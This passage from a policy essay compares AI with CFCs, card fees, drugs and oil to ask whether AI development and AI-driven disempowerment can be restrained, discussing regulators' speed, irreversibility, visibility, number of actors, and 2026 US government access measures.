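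The evidence conflicts on whether AI is speeding up its own development, the question that matters most to both sides. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said in an interview published the next month that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

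In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. That still seems about right for most workers, but it is not much of a guide to the companies that build AI, where adoption has gone much further.

### Five points of comparison

The argument that AI is different can be impossible to refute. AgentMa (2026) complains in *But AI is Different* that people use it to dismiss every historical comparison by imagining a future system powerful enough to be an exception. A commenter replied that history is a decent guide to how fast AI will spread, but that the history of television is no reason to conclude that AI can't automate all mental work. Asking which features made earlier industries easy or hard to restrain, and whether AI has them, is more useful.

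| Point | Easier to restrain | Harder to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Time regulators took | Card fees: two years from the first bill to limits in force | CFCs: 13 years from warning to treaty |
| Undoing the harm | Excess card fees | Ozone loss, overdose deaths |
| Outside observation | CFCs, measurable in the air | Unpublished drug trials |
| Number of actors | A few large CFC producers | Thousands of emissions-testing garages |
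| Companies' own position | DuPont after 1986 | Banks before the 2009 card law |

AI develops quickly, so it resembles the harder cases when governments need a new law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers now release stronger models within months of one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process, which would give regulators more time but no obvious moment to act.

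Some harms are easier to undo than others. An employer who regrets replacing staff can hire again as long as people still learn the skills, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both could cause irreversible disasters, but points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials while AI models spread cheaply. Lost political power might be the hardest to recover, since people would need power to get it back.

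Outsiders can see a chatbot's answers but not how a company trains its models or uses them internally. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to see. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots, notes that replacing tasks within jobs is less visible than eliminating whole jobs. AI Impacts' cases suggest that people hold a technology back more easily when there is a clear line or a vivid disaster, and a gradual loss of influence may involve neither. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would at least give people figures to debate.

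Some AI forecasts depend on far more actors than others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a rule against a dangerous model could work much as the limits on CFCs did. But every employer and government can replace people with AI, and a country that held back alone might lose out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that development could move to places with weaker rules. Rivalry between governments also makes a common rule less likely. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

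### Asking for rules

AI companies resemble DuPont after 1986 in that several of their leaders have called for a slowdown that binds everyone. So far, American AI companies have received something quite different from a treaty.

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

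The Commerce Department used legal power it already had to take an American company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. This is good evidence that regulators can sometimes keep up, and it is hard to call it regulatory capture. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. If outsiders can't see the criteria, they can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike, and companies gain a reason to seek officials' favour.

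The access measures are also a poor test of the two long-range forecasts. A government that examines a model before release might find that it is dangerously good at hacking, but it won't find out whether thousands of employers will use the model to replace people. Governments also want AI for their own armies and offices, so they would have to restrain themselves.

### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
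|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil income lets rulers neglect their citizens | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Competition replaces people with AI until institutions stop serving them | Partly held | Partly held | Untested | Untested |
| States and companies that live on AI income stop investing in people | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

For oil, the payoff premise partly held because rulers who faced a serious threat, as in Oman, gained more by spending on their citizens than by neglecting them. In the second row, the payoff and response premises partly held because some employers have given AI a lot of work, though few have let it make final decisions. None of the premises in the third row has been tested, because no state or large population yet lives in the conditions it describes.
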